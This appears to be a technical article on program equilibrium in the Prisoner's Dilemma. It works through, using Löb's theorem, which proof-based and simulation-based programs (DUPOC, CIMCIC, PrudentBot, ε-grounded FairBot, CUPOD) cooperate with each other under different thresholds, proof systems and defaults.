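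Compatibility between other programs isn't transitive in this way. For example, suppose ε is 0.01 and PrudentBot's threshold is 0.9. CooperateBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other, and so do ε-grounded FairBot and PrudentBot. But PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so CooperateBot's author gets 0.

Compatibility in equilibrium isn't transitive either, although it rules out examples with CooperateBot, which never belongs to an equilibrium. PrudentBot with a threshold of 1, DUPOC, and ε-grounded FairBot all respond to their opponent's behavior. DUPOC is compatible in equilibrium with each of the other two, but this PrudentBot defects against ε-grounded FairBot because ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot.

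An author therefore can't test a new program against one well-known cooperative program and assume mutual cooperation with the rest. With four designs, there are six pairs of different designs to check, and the result for one pair doesn't determine the result for another.

### Programs that mostly cooperate

These definitions treat cooperation as all or nothing. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld asks whether a program should defect every time against an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. He thinks it is clear that reasonable, harmless deviations should still lead to a decent outcome, but much less clear which deviations are harmless.

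The existing designs give very different answers. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability 0.95 regardless of whom it faces. ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01 cooperates with probability

$$0.01 + 0.99 \cdot 0.95 = 0.9505$$

and both authors expect about 2.9. DUPOC can't prove that the opponent cooperates, since sometimes it doesn't, so DUPOC always defects. DUPOC's author then expects 3.85 and the other author 0.05.

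ε-grounded FairBot isn't always so forgiving. Suppose the opponent is another ε-grounded FairBot, with the same ε, that has a small fault: when its simulation returns Cooperate, it defects anyway 5% of the time. Let $r$ be the probability that the regular version cooperates and $f$ the probability that the faulty one does. Then

$$r = 0.01 + 0.99 f, \qquad f = 0.01 + 0.99 \cdot 0.95\, r$$

The solution is roughly $r = 0.29$ and $f = 0.28$, and each author expects a payoff of about 1.6 instead of 3. The fault lowers the payoff this much because the chain of simulations is long. The faulty program runs at every second level of the chain, and once it defects, the programs above it copy the defection. A smaller ε makes the chain longer and lowers the expected payoff further.

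An obvious remedy is to make the condition less strict, but this lets an opponent defect some of the time and still be met with cooperation. Oesterheld mentions that a program could check whether its opponent cooperates with at least a certain probability. A tolerant DUPOC might cooperate if PA proves that this probability is at least 0.9. Two copies of it would still cooperate, by the same argument from Löb's theorem. But an author who knows they are facing it can submit a program that cooperates exactly 90% of the time. That author expects a payoff of 3.1, while the tolerant program's author expects 2.7. Two tolerant copies are therefore compatible, but no longer compatible in equilibrium.

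To remove this incentive, a program only has to cooperate slightly less with an opponent that defects slightly more. An opponent that defects 5% of the time gains 0.05 by doing so. It loses 3 whenever the other program defects in return, so the other program has to defect with a probability of at least

$$\frac{0.05}{3} \approx 1.7\%$$

ε-grounded FairBot defects against the unconditional 95% cooperator about 5% of the time, and DUPOC defects 100% of the time. Both are enough to make the deviation unprofitable. The equilibrium condition sets a minimum for the punishment, but it doesn't determine how far above that minimum a program should go.

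## Why simulation-based and proof-based programs cooperate with each other

DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot with threshold θ, and ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with each other and with copies of themselves, provided that 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε. In each of these pairings, neither author could get more by submitting a different program. Oesterheld proved this theorem in a November 2022 note, which completed the set of proofs for the six pairs of different designs.

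Earlier papers had already proved some of the cases. Each pair appears once in this table, with the source of its proof:

| | ε-grounded FairBot | DUPOC | CIMCIC | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | Oesterheld (2018) | | | |
| **DUPOC** | Oesterheld (2022) | Barasz and colleagues | | |
| **CIMCIC** | Oesterheld (2022) | Critch and colleagues | Critch and colleagues | |
| **PrudentBot** | Oesterheld (2022) | Barasz and colleagues | Oesterheld (2022) | Barasz and colleagues |

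When half of all authors use one version of Cooperate with Copies and half use another, each author's expected payoff is 2. If they instead choose among these four designs, each author gets 3, whatever the share of each design. Cooperate with Copies defects against all four designs, and they defect against it, except that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε.

### DUPOC against ε-grounded FairBot

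It isn't obvious that these two programs cooperate, because DUPOC searches for a proof about what ε-grounded FairBot does, and ε-grounded FairBot usually chooses its action by running DUPOC. DUPOC's search is therefore about a program that usually runs the same search. Löb's theorem resolves this circularity much as it does for two copies of DUPOC.

Let $D$ be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot", and let $E$ be "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DUPOC".

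1. If there is a proof of $E$, DUPOC finds it and cooperates. This follows from DUPOC's text, so PA can prove it: $\vdash \Box E \rightarrow D$.
2. Suppose that DUPOC cooperates. ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates without looking, or runs DUPOC and copies its cooperation. It cooperates in both cases, and this follows from its text: $\vdash D \rightarrow E$.
3. Together, these give $\vdash \Box E \rightarrow E$.
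4. By Löb's theorem, $\vdash E$.
5. A proof of $E$ therefore exists. DUPOC finds it and cooperates, and by step 2 ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too.

This match needs at most one simulation, because ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or simulates DUPOC, and DUPOC doesn't simulate anything. Two copies of ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01 need 99 simulations on average. However, simulating DUPOC includes running its entire proof search.

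Oesterheld attributes the result to the fact that playing against ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy. The similarity is in step 2, which doesn't depend on how DUPOC works. For any opponent X, PA can prove that if X cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot, then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with X. The same is true of two identical programs, because they do the same thing. The proof doesn't use the converse, which holds for a copy but can fail for ε-grounded FairBot because it sometimes cooperates with a program that defects.

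### CIMCIC against ε-grounded FairBot

CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Against ε-grounded FairBot, step 2 above already provides that implication, with CIMCIC in place of DUPOC:

$$\vdash\; \text{CIMCIC}(\varepsilon\text{GFB}) = \text{Cooperate} \;\rightarrow\; \varepsilon\text{GFB}(\text{CIMCIC}) = \text{Cooperate}$$

Here εGFB is short for ε-grounded FairBot. CIMCIC finds the proof and cooperates. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, either at random or because it copies CIMCIC. The argument doesn't need Löb's theorem, because PA can prove the implication from ε-grounded FairBot's source code without first proving what CIMCIC does.

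CIMCIC only searches for a proof that if it cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. It doesn't also have to prove the converse, which Filan wondered about when Oesterheld explained this in their interview. Once CIMCIC cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot sees this in its simulation and cooperates too.

### How PA reasons about a program that flips coins

These proofs treat "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DUPOC" as either true or false. But ε-grounded FairBot uses random numbers, and most earlier work on proof-based programs covered only deterministic ones. Oesterheld handles this by giving each program an infinite string of random bits as input, along with the opponent's text, so that its behavior is determined for any given string.

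Suppose ε is 1/128. ε-grounded FairBot then looks at the first seven bits of its string:

```
ε-grounded FairBot (opponent's text, own text, random bits):
    if the first seven bits are all 0:
        return Cooperate
    return opponent(own text)
```

The statement $E$ now means that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DUPOC whatever the bits are. The proof in PA that $D$ implies $E$ has only two cases. If the first seven bits are all 0, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it returns whatever DUPOC returns, which is Cooperate by assumption. PA is a theory of whole numbers, not infinite strings, but only the first seven bits matter here, and they can take only 128 values.

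PA can handle statements about probability in the same way, by counting. Against DefectBot, ε-grounded FairBot defects for 127 of the 128 possible values, so it defects with probability 127/128, or about 0.992. Finding 116 values for which the program defects is enough to prove that this probability is at least 0.9.

Some facts about ε-grounded FairBot are harder to prove in PA, such as that it halts with probability 1 against a copy of itself. The theorem doesn't require such a proof, because no proof-based program takes part in that match.

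### The pairs with PrudentBot

To cooperate, PrudentBot needs a proof that the opponent cooperates with it and a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ.

ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, so it passes the test if θ is at most 1 − ε and fails if θ is any higher. PA can prove this by counting, without the extra axiom in PA+1, because it only has to know that DefectBot defects. Since PA can prove that the condition about DefectBot holds, the only condition left is the one that PrudentBot shares with DUPOC. The five steps above then work with PrudentBot in place of DUPOC, and both programs cooperate.

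CIMCIC requires one more step because PA can't prove that it defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can prove this, as it can for a copy of PrudentBot, and PA can check that proof.

Now let $A$ be "CIMCIC cooperates with PrudentBot" and let $B$ be "PrudentBot cooperates with CIMCIC". PrudentBot's condition about DefectBot is satisfied, so a proof of $A$ is enough to make it cooperate. A proof of $B$ is enough to make CIMCIC cooperate, since anyone who has proved $B$ has also proved "if $A$, then $B$". PA therefore proves

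$$\Box A \rightarrow B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box B \rightarrow A$$

These are the same two implications as for a pair of DUPOCs with different texts, and Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues use this argument for PrudentBot and DUPOC. Critch and colleagues use a version with limits on proof length for DUPOC and CIMCIC, where there is no condition about DefectBot to check.

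A computer can also work out what proof-based programs do against each other. DUPOC, CIMCIC and the original PrudentBot are all modal agents, and an algorithm can compute what any two modal agents do from the logical conditions in their code. Two of the researchers behind Barasz and colleagues' paper wrote a program that checked its results this way. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a formalisation of this theory in Lean 4, a language for computer-checkable proofs, with an automated pipeline that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. ε-grounded FairBot isn't a modal agent, because it responds to what its opponent does and not to what PA can prove about it, so the pairs in the table's first column need separate proofs.

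### Which programs DUPOC cooperates with

The proof for DUPOC and ε-grounded FairBot uses only one fact about ε-grounded FairBot: PA can prove that it cooperates if DUPOC does. Any other program X with this property would do just as well. Let $P$ be the statement "X cooperates with DUPOC". By definition, DUPOC cooperates with X exactly when PA proves $P$, so "DUPOC cooperates with X" is the same statement as $\Box P$. This means that

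$$\text{“if DUPOC cooperates with X, then X cooperates with DUPOC”}$$

is just another way of writing $\Box P \rightarrow P$. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this, it also proves $P$, and DUPOC cooperates. Conversely, if DUPOC cooperates with X, then PA proves $P$, and the implication follows trivially. So DUPOC cooperates with exactly those programs that provably cooperate whenever DUPOC does.

DUPOC looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, while CIMCIC looks only for a proof that its opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does. By Löb's theorem, DUPOC would make the same choice against any given opponent if it looked instead for a proof of the weaker statement that the opponent cooperates if DUPOC does.

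It matters that the implication is provable and not just true. If PA is sound, the implication is true for every program, including DefectBot, because DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But PA can't prove the implication for DefectBot. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, so if it could also prove the implication, it could prove that DUPOC defects too. It would then have proved that PA contains no proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates, which would amount to proving its own consistency.

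CIMCIC is built to follow the same rule, with CIMCIC in place of DUPOC. PrudentBot also follows it against opponents that pass its DefectBot test. Against any opponent, ε-grounded FairBot provably cooperates whenever the opponent does, which is why it cooperates with all three proof-based designs.

### Critch's fairness criterion

Andrew Critch had already stated a general condition for cooperation in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, a 2016 preprint whose journal version appeared in 2019. His condition applies to programs with a limit on proof length. Write $\Box_n P$ for "there is a proof of $P$ with at most $n$ characters". Let $A_k$ be a program with a parameter $k$, and let $G$ be an increasing function that is never negative. The program is G-fair if, for every opponent X,

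$$\vdash\; \Box_{\,k+G(\text{length of X})}\big[X(A_k) = \text{Cooperate}\big] \;\rightarrow\; A_k(X) = \text{Cooperate}$$

A program is G-fair if one can prove that it cooperates whenever there is a sufficiently short proof that its opponent cooperates. The function $G$ allows longer proofs when the opponent's text is longer. Critch proves that any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other if $G$ grows fast enough and the programs' parameters, which can differ, are both large enough.

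Critch names only one program that meets the criterion, his version of DUPOC, whose search limit is $k + G(\text{length of X})$. CIMCIC also meets the criterion if its limit is slightly higher, because a proof that the opponent cooperates needs only a few more lines to become a proof of CIMCIC's implication.

PrudentBot isn't G-fair. There is a very short proof that CooperateBot cooperates with it, but PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot anyway.

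ε-grounded FairBot isn't G-fair either, although for a less obvious reason. Suppose the opponent is DefectBot. PA would have to prove, for every $k$, that a proof of "DefectBot cooperates" within the length limit would make ε-grounded FairBot cooperate. But ε-grounded FairBot doesn't look for proofs. It runs DefectBot and usually defects, whatever PA proves. PA could therefore establish the implication only by showing that no such proof exists at any length, which again amounts to proving its own consistency. DUPOC doesn't have this problem because it really would cooperate if it found such a proof.

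Critch's theorem therefore covers only one of the six pairs of different designs, DUPOC and CIMCIC. The other five pairs each include ε-grounded FairBot or PrudentBot, and they cooperate without meeting the theorem's criterion, so the criterion is sufficient for cooperation but not necessary.

Unlike Oesterheld's theorem, which covers only four designs, the criterion also covers programs that nobody has written yet. Two authors who don't know each other's designs can each check their own program against it, and if both pass, the programs cooperate once the search limits are large enough.

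A program can meet the criterion without being a sensible choice. CooperateBot is G-fair because it always cooperates, including whenever a proof exists. CooperateBot and DUPOC cooperate with each other, as the theorem predicts, but DUPOC's author could get a payoff of 4 by switching to DefectBot.

### Why each pair is also an equilibrium

In Oesterheld's theorem, both programs are also best responses as long as ε is at most 2/3, because each author gets 3 and no program averages more than that against any of the four designs.

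The upper limit on ε matters only for this part of the theorem. If ε is 0.8, DUPOC and ε-grounded FairBot still cooperate by the same proof. But DUPOC's author could switch to DefectBot and expect a payoff of 3.4, so the pair is no longer an equilibrium. The proofs of cooperation don't use the payoffs, so they hold for any version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and only the bound on ε has to change with the payoffs.

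The lower limit on ε matters only when ε-grounded FairBot meets a copy of itself. If ε is 0, the program becomes Copy the Opponent, which never halts against itself. But DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot don't run their opponents, so Copy the Opponent cooperates with all three. It passes PrudentBot's test even with a threshold of 1, because it defects against DefectBot every time.

### Where the theorem stops

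The theorem is about two players. With three, a program that simulates both of its opponents with probability 1 − ε starts an average of

$$2(1-\varepsilon)$$

simulations each time it runs. For ε = 0.01 this is 1.98, and each of those simulations starts another 1.98 on average, so they multiply faster than they end. An ε of at least 1/2 would stop the growth, but as Filan remarks, a program like that doesn't really simulate much. Cooper and colleagues later solved this problem by passing the same random numbers to all the simulated programs, so that they all stop at the same point. Oesterheld's theorem doesn't cover these programs. He also notes that none of the approaches he compares is enough to recover Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players.

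The theorem is also about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one way to cooperate and so only one cooperative outcome for programs to reach.

The proof searches in the theorem have no limit on length, which is a problem for ε-grounded FairBot because it has to run them. Oesterheld thinks that adding a limit makes little difference to his results, since Critch had shown that DUPOC still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. But Critch and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a version of PrudentBot with limited proof length exists.

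Finally, the theorem names only four designs, although its method works for some others. Critch and colleagues describe a probabilistic version of DUPOC that searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least $q$, and cooperates with probability $q$ if it finds one. Suppose $q$ is 0.9 and the opponent is ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01. If there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability at least 0.9, then the probabilistic DUPOC cooperates with probability 0.9, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability

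$$0.01 + 0.99 \cdot 0.9 = 0.901$$

This is at least 0.9, so PA can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the statement, and both programs cooperate about 90% of the time. However, they aren't in equilibrium, because a player who submits the probabilistic version expects a payoff of about 2.8 and could get 3 by submitting ordinary DUPOC.

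## Thresholds, proof systems and defaults that make cooperative programs defect

The four designs cooperate with each other only if θ is at most 1 − ε. The theorem also relies on two choices that are easier to overlook, which are that all the proof-based programs search PA for a proof about their opponent and that they all defect if they find none. Authors who write separately can easily choose differently. Each program often still cooperates with its own copy, so testing it against a copy doesn't reveal the mismatch.

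### PrudentBot's threshold against ε

ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε. If PrudentBot's threshold θ is higher than that, PA+1 can prove that ε-grounded FairBot falls short of the threshold, so it can't also prove the opposite unless it is inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore defects. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates without looking with probability ε, and otherwise copies the defection. The expected payoffs are

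$$\text{PrudentBot's author: } 4\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon) = 1 + 3\varepsilon, \qquad \text{the other author: } 1 - \varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.05, these are 1.15 and 0.95. Both authors would have had 3 if θ had been 0.95 or lower.

The original PrudentBot has a threshold of 1, so it defects against ε-grounded FairBot for every ε above 0. Even if ε is one in a million, PrudentBot can't prove that ε-grounded FairBot always defects against DefectBot, though it almost always does.

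Oesterheld is inconsistent about the boundary case, where θ is exactly 1 − ε. PrudentBot defects there according to his proposition on this pair, but cooperates according to the proposition's proof and his main theorem. As written, PrudentBot requires a probability of at least θ, so a probability equal to θ is enough and the two programs cooperate.

When θ is too high, each author could have earned 3 by submitting a different program, so the pair isn't an equilibrium. The simplest repair is for PrudentBot's author to lower θ. Oesterheld's note leaves the choice of θ open and does not contain the following argument for a low one. A deterministic opponent defects against DefectBot either always or never, so every θ above 0 gives the same result against it. For example, PrudentBot still defects against CooperateBot with a threshold of 0.01. A low threshold also doesn't let anyone exploit PrudentBot,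 because PrudentBot still requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with it.

The payoffs even suggest a particular value. If an opponent cooperates with DefectBot with probability $p$, then DefectBot's author expects $1 + 3p$ against it. This is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation only if $p$ is above 2/3, which means that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability below 1/3. A threshold of 1/3 therefore rejects exactly those opponents against which DefectBot would earn more than 3. It accepts every ε-grounded FairBot with ε up to 2/3, and these are the only ones that belong to a cooperative equilibrium anyway. In terms of the general payoffs $T$, $R$ and $P$, the threshold is

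$$\theta = \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

PrudentBot's author could choose this threshold without knowing the other author's ε, but the ε-grounded FairBot's author can't count on PrudentBot's author having chosen it.

### Probabilistic programs with different probabilities

Critch and colleagues introduced the probabilistic version of DUPOC to address a common question, whether their results depend on the rigidity of logic. They answer "roughly speaking, no". The program cooperates with probability $q$ if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. They prove that two copies find their proofs if $q$ is at least 0.5 and the search limit is large enough. The probability that both cooperate is then at least $2q - 1$, or $q^2$ if their random numbers are independent. For $q = 0.9$, these values are 0.8 and 0.81.

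This theorem assumes both players choose the same $q$. The paper doesn't consider different values, but the outcome follows quickly from the program's text. Suppose player 1 chooses 0.90 and player 2 chooses 0.91.

1. Player 1's program never cooperates with probability above 0.90, whatever it proves. The statement that it cooperates with probability at least 0.91 is false, so player 2's program finds no proof of it and defects.
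2. Player 2's program now never cooperates, so player 1's program finds no proof either, and it defects too.

Each author gets 1, whereas two copies with $q = 0.90$ would have earned their authors 2.80 each, and two copies with $q = 0.91$ would have earned 2.82 each. Although these programs respond to behavior instead of text, a difference of 0.01 makes both defect, just as an extra space does with copy-checkers.

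Two copies are also in equilibrium for any $q$. Against the version with $q = 0.9$, an author can't do better than to cooperate provably with probability 0.9, since cooperating more would lower the author's payoff and cooperating less would make the other program defect. There is one such equilibrium for each $q$, so there are infinitely many, and programs from different equilibria don't cooperate with each other.

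Ordinary DUPOC is the version with $q = 1$, so it defects against all the others. CIMCIC and PrudentBot defect too, because they also need cooperation to be certain. ε-grounded FairBot is the exception, because it always cooperates at least as often as its opponent.

Using two numbers can make mismatched programs compatible. Each program cooperates with probability $q$ but requires its opponent to cooperate only with some lower probability $r$. By Löb's theorem, two such programs cooperate whenever each one's $q$ is at least the other's $r$. However, the other author gains by cooperating only as often as $r$ requires, as with the tolerant DUPOC, which has $q = 1$ and $r = 0.9$. The programs are therefore in equilibrium only if each cooperates exactly as often as the other requires.

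### Stronger and weaker proof systems

PA+1 adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. An author could use any of these systems in a DUPOC, and might think a stronger one is better because it proves more.

Two DUPOCs cooperate even if one searches PA and the other PA+1. Every proof in PA is also a proof in PA+1, and PA can verify this. A proof in PA that one program cooperates therefore makes the other cooperate, whichever of the two systems it searches. This gives the same two implications as when both search PA, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that both cooperate.

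Barasz and colleagues state a more general condition. Both systems must be able to prove every theorem of a common core, a system in which Löb's theorem holds, and the core must be able to prove that they can. The two systems may even contradict each other. In their example, a DUPOC that searches PA+1 cooperates with one that searches PA plus the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*, because PA is the common core and neither program needs any axiom beyond PA.

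The false axiom does matter against other opponents. One example, not taken from the paper, is a program that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and otherwise defects. If PA is consistent, this program defects against everyone. But the axiom that PA is inconsistent immediately implies that the program cooperates, so the DUPOC with that axiom cooperates with it, and the DUPOC's author gets 0.

With PrudentBot, it is possible for a DUPOC's proof system to be sound and still cause trouble. Barasz and colleagues don't discuss PrudentBot against a DUPOC that searches PA+1, but their reasoning about PrudentBot determines what happens:

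1. This DUPOC would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA+1 proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 proves that DefectBot defects, so this would make PA+1 inconsistent.
2. To prove that this DUPOC defects against DefectBot, one therefore has to prove that PA+1 is consistent.
3. PrudentBot searches for this proof in PA+1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA+1 can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so PrudentBot finds nothing and defects.
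4. The DUPOC can't prove that PrudentBot cooperates, because it doesn't. It defects as well.

Each author gets 1. Lowering θ doesn't help unless it reaches 0, because the DUPOC is deterministic and PrudentBot can't prove anything about the DUPOC's action against DefectBot. The same argument applies to a CIMCIC that searches PA+1.

In his interview with Oesterheld, Filan pointed out that program authors have to coordinate on proof systems, because if one program uses a system that is too strong, the other has difficulty proving things about it.

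PrudentBot's author can avoid this failure by having it run the DefectBot test in a stronger system. Barasz and colleagues remark that PrudentBot could run the test in PA+n for a much higher n, and that this would let it cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. PA+2 proves that PA+1 is consistent, so a DUPOC that searches PA+1 passes the test when PrudentBot runs it in PA+2. In general, a PrudentBot that tests in PA+n cooperates with a DUPOC that searches PA+m if n is greater than m.

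Raising n also doesn't stop PrudentBots from cooperating with each other, even when their values of n differ. They all use plain PA to check whether the opponent cooperates with them, so PA+1 is enough to prove that they defect against DefectBot.

Choosing a proof system for DUPOC is harder, because a weak system is better against PrudentBot but some opponents require a strong one. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of such opponents called WaitFairBot. WaitFairBot with parameter $K$ cooperates if PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+K is consistent. No actual program could verify the second condition, but it is easy to state in logic. If PA+K is in fact consistent, the condition never stops WaitFairBot from cooperating, but it makes that cooperation harder to prove, because any proof that WaitFairBot cooperates also proves that PA+K is consistent. A DUPOC can find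 such a proof only if its own system is stronger than PA+K.

A DUPOC with a stronger system does cooperate with WaitFairBot. Suppose PA+K proves that DUPOC cooperates. DUPOC's system can prove that this proof exists and that PA+K is consistent, so it proves that WaitFairBot cooperates, and DUPOC then cooperates. This argument can be formalized in PA+K, so by Löb's theorem PA+K proves that DUPOC cooperates.

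These are the outcomes for four versions of DUPOC, worked out from the definitions:

| System that DUPOC searches | Against PrudentBot that tests in PA+1 | Against PrudentBot that tests in PA+3 | Against WaitFairBot with $K = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PA** | both cooperate | both cooperate | both defect |
| **PA+1** | both defect | both cooperate | both defect |
| **PA+2** | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |
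| **PA+3** | both defect | both defect | both cooperate |

No version of DUPOC cooperates with all three opponents, and no proof system is strong enough for DUPOC to cooperate with every WaitFairBot. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once $K$ is large enough. They doubt that some of their stranger examples, such as TrollBot, would arise naturally, and WaitFairBot seems unlikely to arise naturally too. PrudentBot is a more realistic opponent, which is a reason to write DUPOC with plain PA.

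### A program that cooperates by default

CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") has the opposite default from DUPOC:

```
CUPOD (opponent's text, own text):
    if PA proves "opponent(CUPOD) = Defect":
        return Defect
    return Cooperate
```

CUPOD seems more cooperative than DUPOC. If PA is sound, CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, and DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Critch and colleagues report that many readers therefore expect CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily. CUPOD also does as well as DUPOC against the two simplest opponents, since both cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against DefectBot.

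Two CUPODs defect against each other, and each author gets 1. The proof is the same one from Löb's theorem that makes two DUPOCs cooperate, with the actions swapped. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and here each program finds one.

Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to institutions that let others inspect their rules. Two institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If they then become transparent, an expectation of defection can become self-fulfilling. They suggest that such institutions adopt policies more like DUPOC's before revealing how they work.

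CUPOD does even worse against the proof-based designs that cooperate with each other. CUPOD cooperates when its search fails, and PA can't prove that any search in PA fails. PA therefore can't prove that CUPOD cooperates with anyone, even CooperateBot. DUPOC, by contrast, cooperates when its search succeeds, which PA can verify.

Suppose DUPOC meets CUPOD and neither has a limit on proof length. DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD defects only if it finds a proof that DUPOC defects. Either proof would show that the other program's search fails. Neither proof exists in PA, so both programs follow their defaults. DUPOC defects and its author gets 4, while CUPOD cooperates and its author gets 0.

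Against CUPOD, CIMCIC and PrudentBot also get 4 and leave CUPOD's author with 0. To cooperate, PrudentBot needs the same proof as DUPOC, and CIMCIC needs a proof that its own cooperation implies CUPOD's. If PA could prove that implication, it could also prove that CIMCIC cooperates, and therefore that CUPOD does, but PA can't prove that CUPOD cooperates. CUPOD's search fails against both programs too, because a proof that its opponent defects would again be a proof that a search in PA fails, which PA can't prove.

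This also means that CUPOD without a proof limit is never part of an equilibrium. The other author could always get 4 by switching to DUPOC, so in an equilibrium they would already be getting 4. CUPOD's author would then get 0, and could get at least 1 by switching to DefectBot. Two CUPODs both defect, as two DefectBots do, but only the DefectBots are in equilibrium.

### What has happened to the open problems

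These arguments about CUPOD's opponents aren't from a published paper, and they don't carry over directly to programs with a limit on proof length. PA can prove that a limited search fails, if only by listing every possible proof up to the limit and checking that none of them works. That proof is far too long for a program with a similar limit to find, but a shorter one might exist.

Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that a limited DUPOC also defects against a limited CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, and they listed this as an open problem. They considered a symmetry argument for the conjecture but noted that it has a gap. The argument is that DUPOC and CUPOD are mirror images, so they should take opposite actions, and DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates. However, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in DUPOC's text doesn't swap them inside the proof checker, so one action might be easier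 to prove things about than the other.

Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap in 2026 by designing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of PA and two extra symbols, one for each action, with an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1. The axiom doesn't determine which is which. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any proof in this system and swap the two symbols everywhere. The result is another valid proof of the same length.
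2. Swapping the actions in DUPOC's text gives CUPOD's text, and the reverse. A proof that CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC therefore becomes a proof, of the same length, that DUPOC defects against CUPOD.
3. If both programs have the same limit, their searches therefore either both succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. The system is sound, so DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Both searches must fail.
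5. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

This holds for every limit, and Duclaux and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean. The conjecture is therefore true for their system when both programs have the same limit. Critch and colleagues had left their proof system more general, and the argument doesn't cover systems without this symmetry.

They also left open what CUPOD does against CIMCIC. Without a limit on proof length, CIMCIC defects and CUPOD cooperates, as above. When proof length is limited, Duclaux and colleagues reduce the problem to an unsolved question about how long a proof of consistency has to be.

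A third open problem was about DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent"), another program from the 2022 paper. DIMCID searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. This is meant to avoid exploitation while cooperating with everyone else. Critch and colleagues proved that two copies of DIMCID defect against each other, as do DIMCID and CUPOD. They thought DIMCID would cooperate with CooperateBot, and left its match with DUPOC open.

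Duclaux and colleagues showed that DIMCID defects against everyone once its proof limit is large enough. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects can be extended by one step to prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects". DIMCID would find this proof and defect. PA can therefore prove that if DIMCID's defection is provable, DIMCID defects. Again by Löb's theorem, it follows that DIMCID defects. The argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so it applies to CooperateBot too, and DIMCID's author gets 4 from that match instead of 3. DUPOC can't prove that a defecting program cooperates, so DUPOC and DIMCID both defect.

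CIMCIC also searches for an implication that begins with its own cooperation, but it doesn't have this problem. The proof that DIMCID defects leads it to defect, whereas a proof that CIMCIC defects would lead it to cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion false. A quick reader could easily mistake the two programs for equally cautious versions of the same idea.

### Defaults in programs that simulate

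ε-grounded FairBot can cooperate with CUPOD, but this depends on what CUPOD counts as proof of defection. Critch and colleagues define CUPOD for opponents that don't randomise, so its author has to choose. Suppose CUPOD defects if PA proves that its opponent defects with probability at least δ. The following results come from applying the definitions and Löb's theorem to this version.

When δ is 1, CUPOD defects only if it finds a proof that ε-grounded FairBot defects with certainty. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε whatever CUPOD does, so CUPOD finds no proof and cooperates. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, and each author gets 3. The pair still isn't an equilibrium, because the author of ε-grounded FairBot could get 4 by submitting DUPOC instead.

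If δ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs defect instead. Let $F$ be the statement "ε-grounded FairBot defects against CUPOD with probability at least δ".

1. If PA proves $F$, CUPOD defects.
2. If CUPOD defects, ε-grounded FairBot defects with probability 1 − ε, which is at least δ, so $F$ is true.
3. PA can therefore prove $\Box F \rightarrow F$, and by Löb's theorem it proves $F$.

CUPOD finds the proof and defects. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, its author gets 1.15 and the other author gets 0.95, the same payoffs as with a PrudentBot whose threshold is too high.

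PrudentBot, with threshold θ, cooperates if ε is at most 1 − θ, but CUPOD, with threshold δ, cooperates only if ε is greater than 1 − δ. If θ is 0.9 and δ is 0.99, both cooperate when ε is 0.05, only PrudentBot cooperates when ε is 0.01, and only CUPOD cooperates when ε is 0.2. If θ is 0.99 and δ is 0.9, no value of ε makes both cooperate.

Copy the Opponent, which has ε = 0, defects against CUPOD even if δ is 1, because nothing prevents PA from proving that it defects with probability 1.

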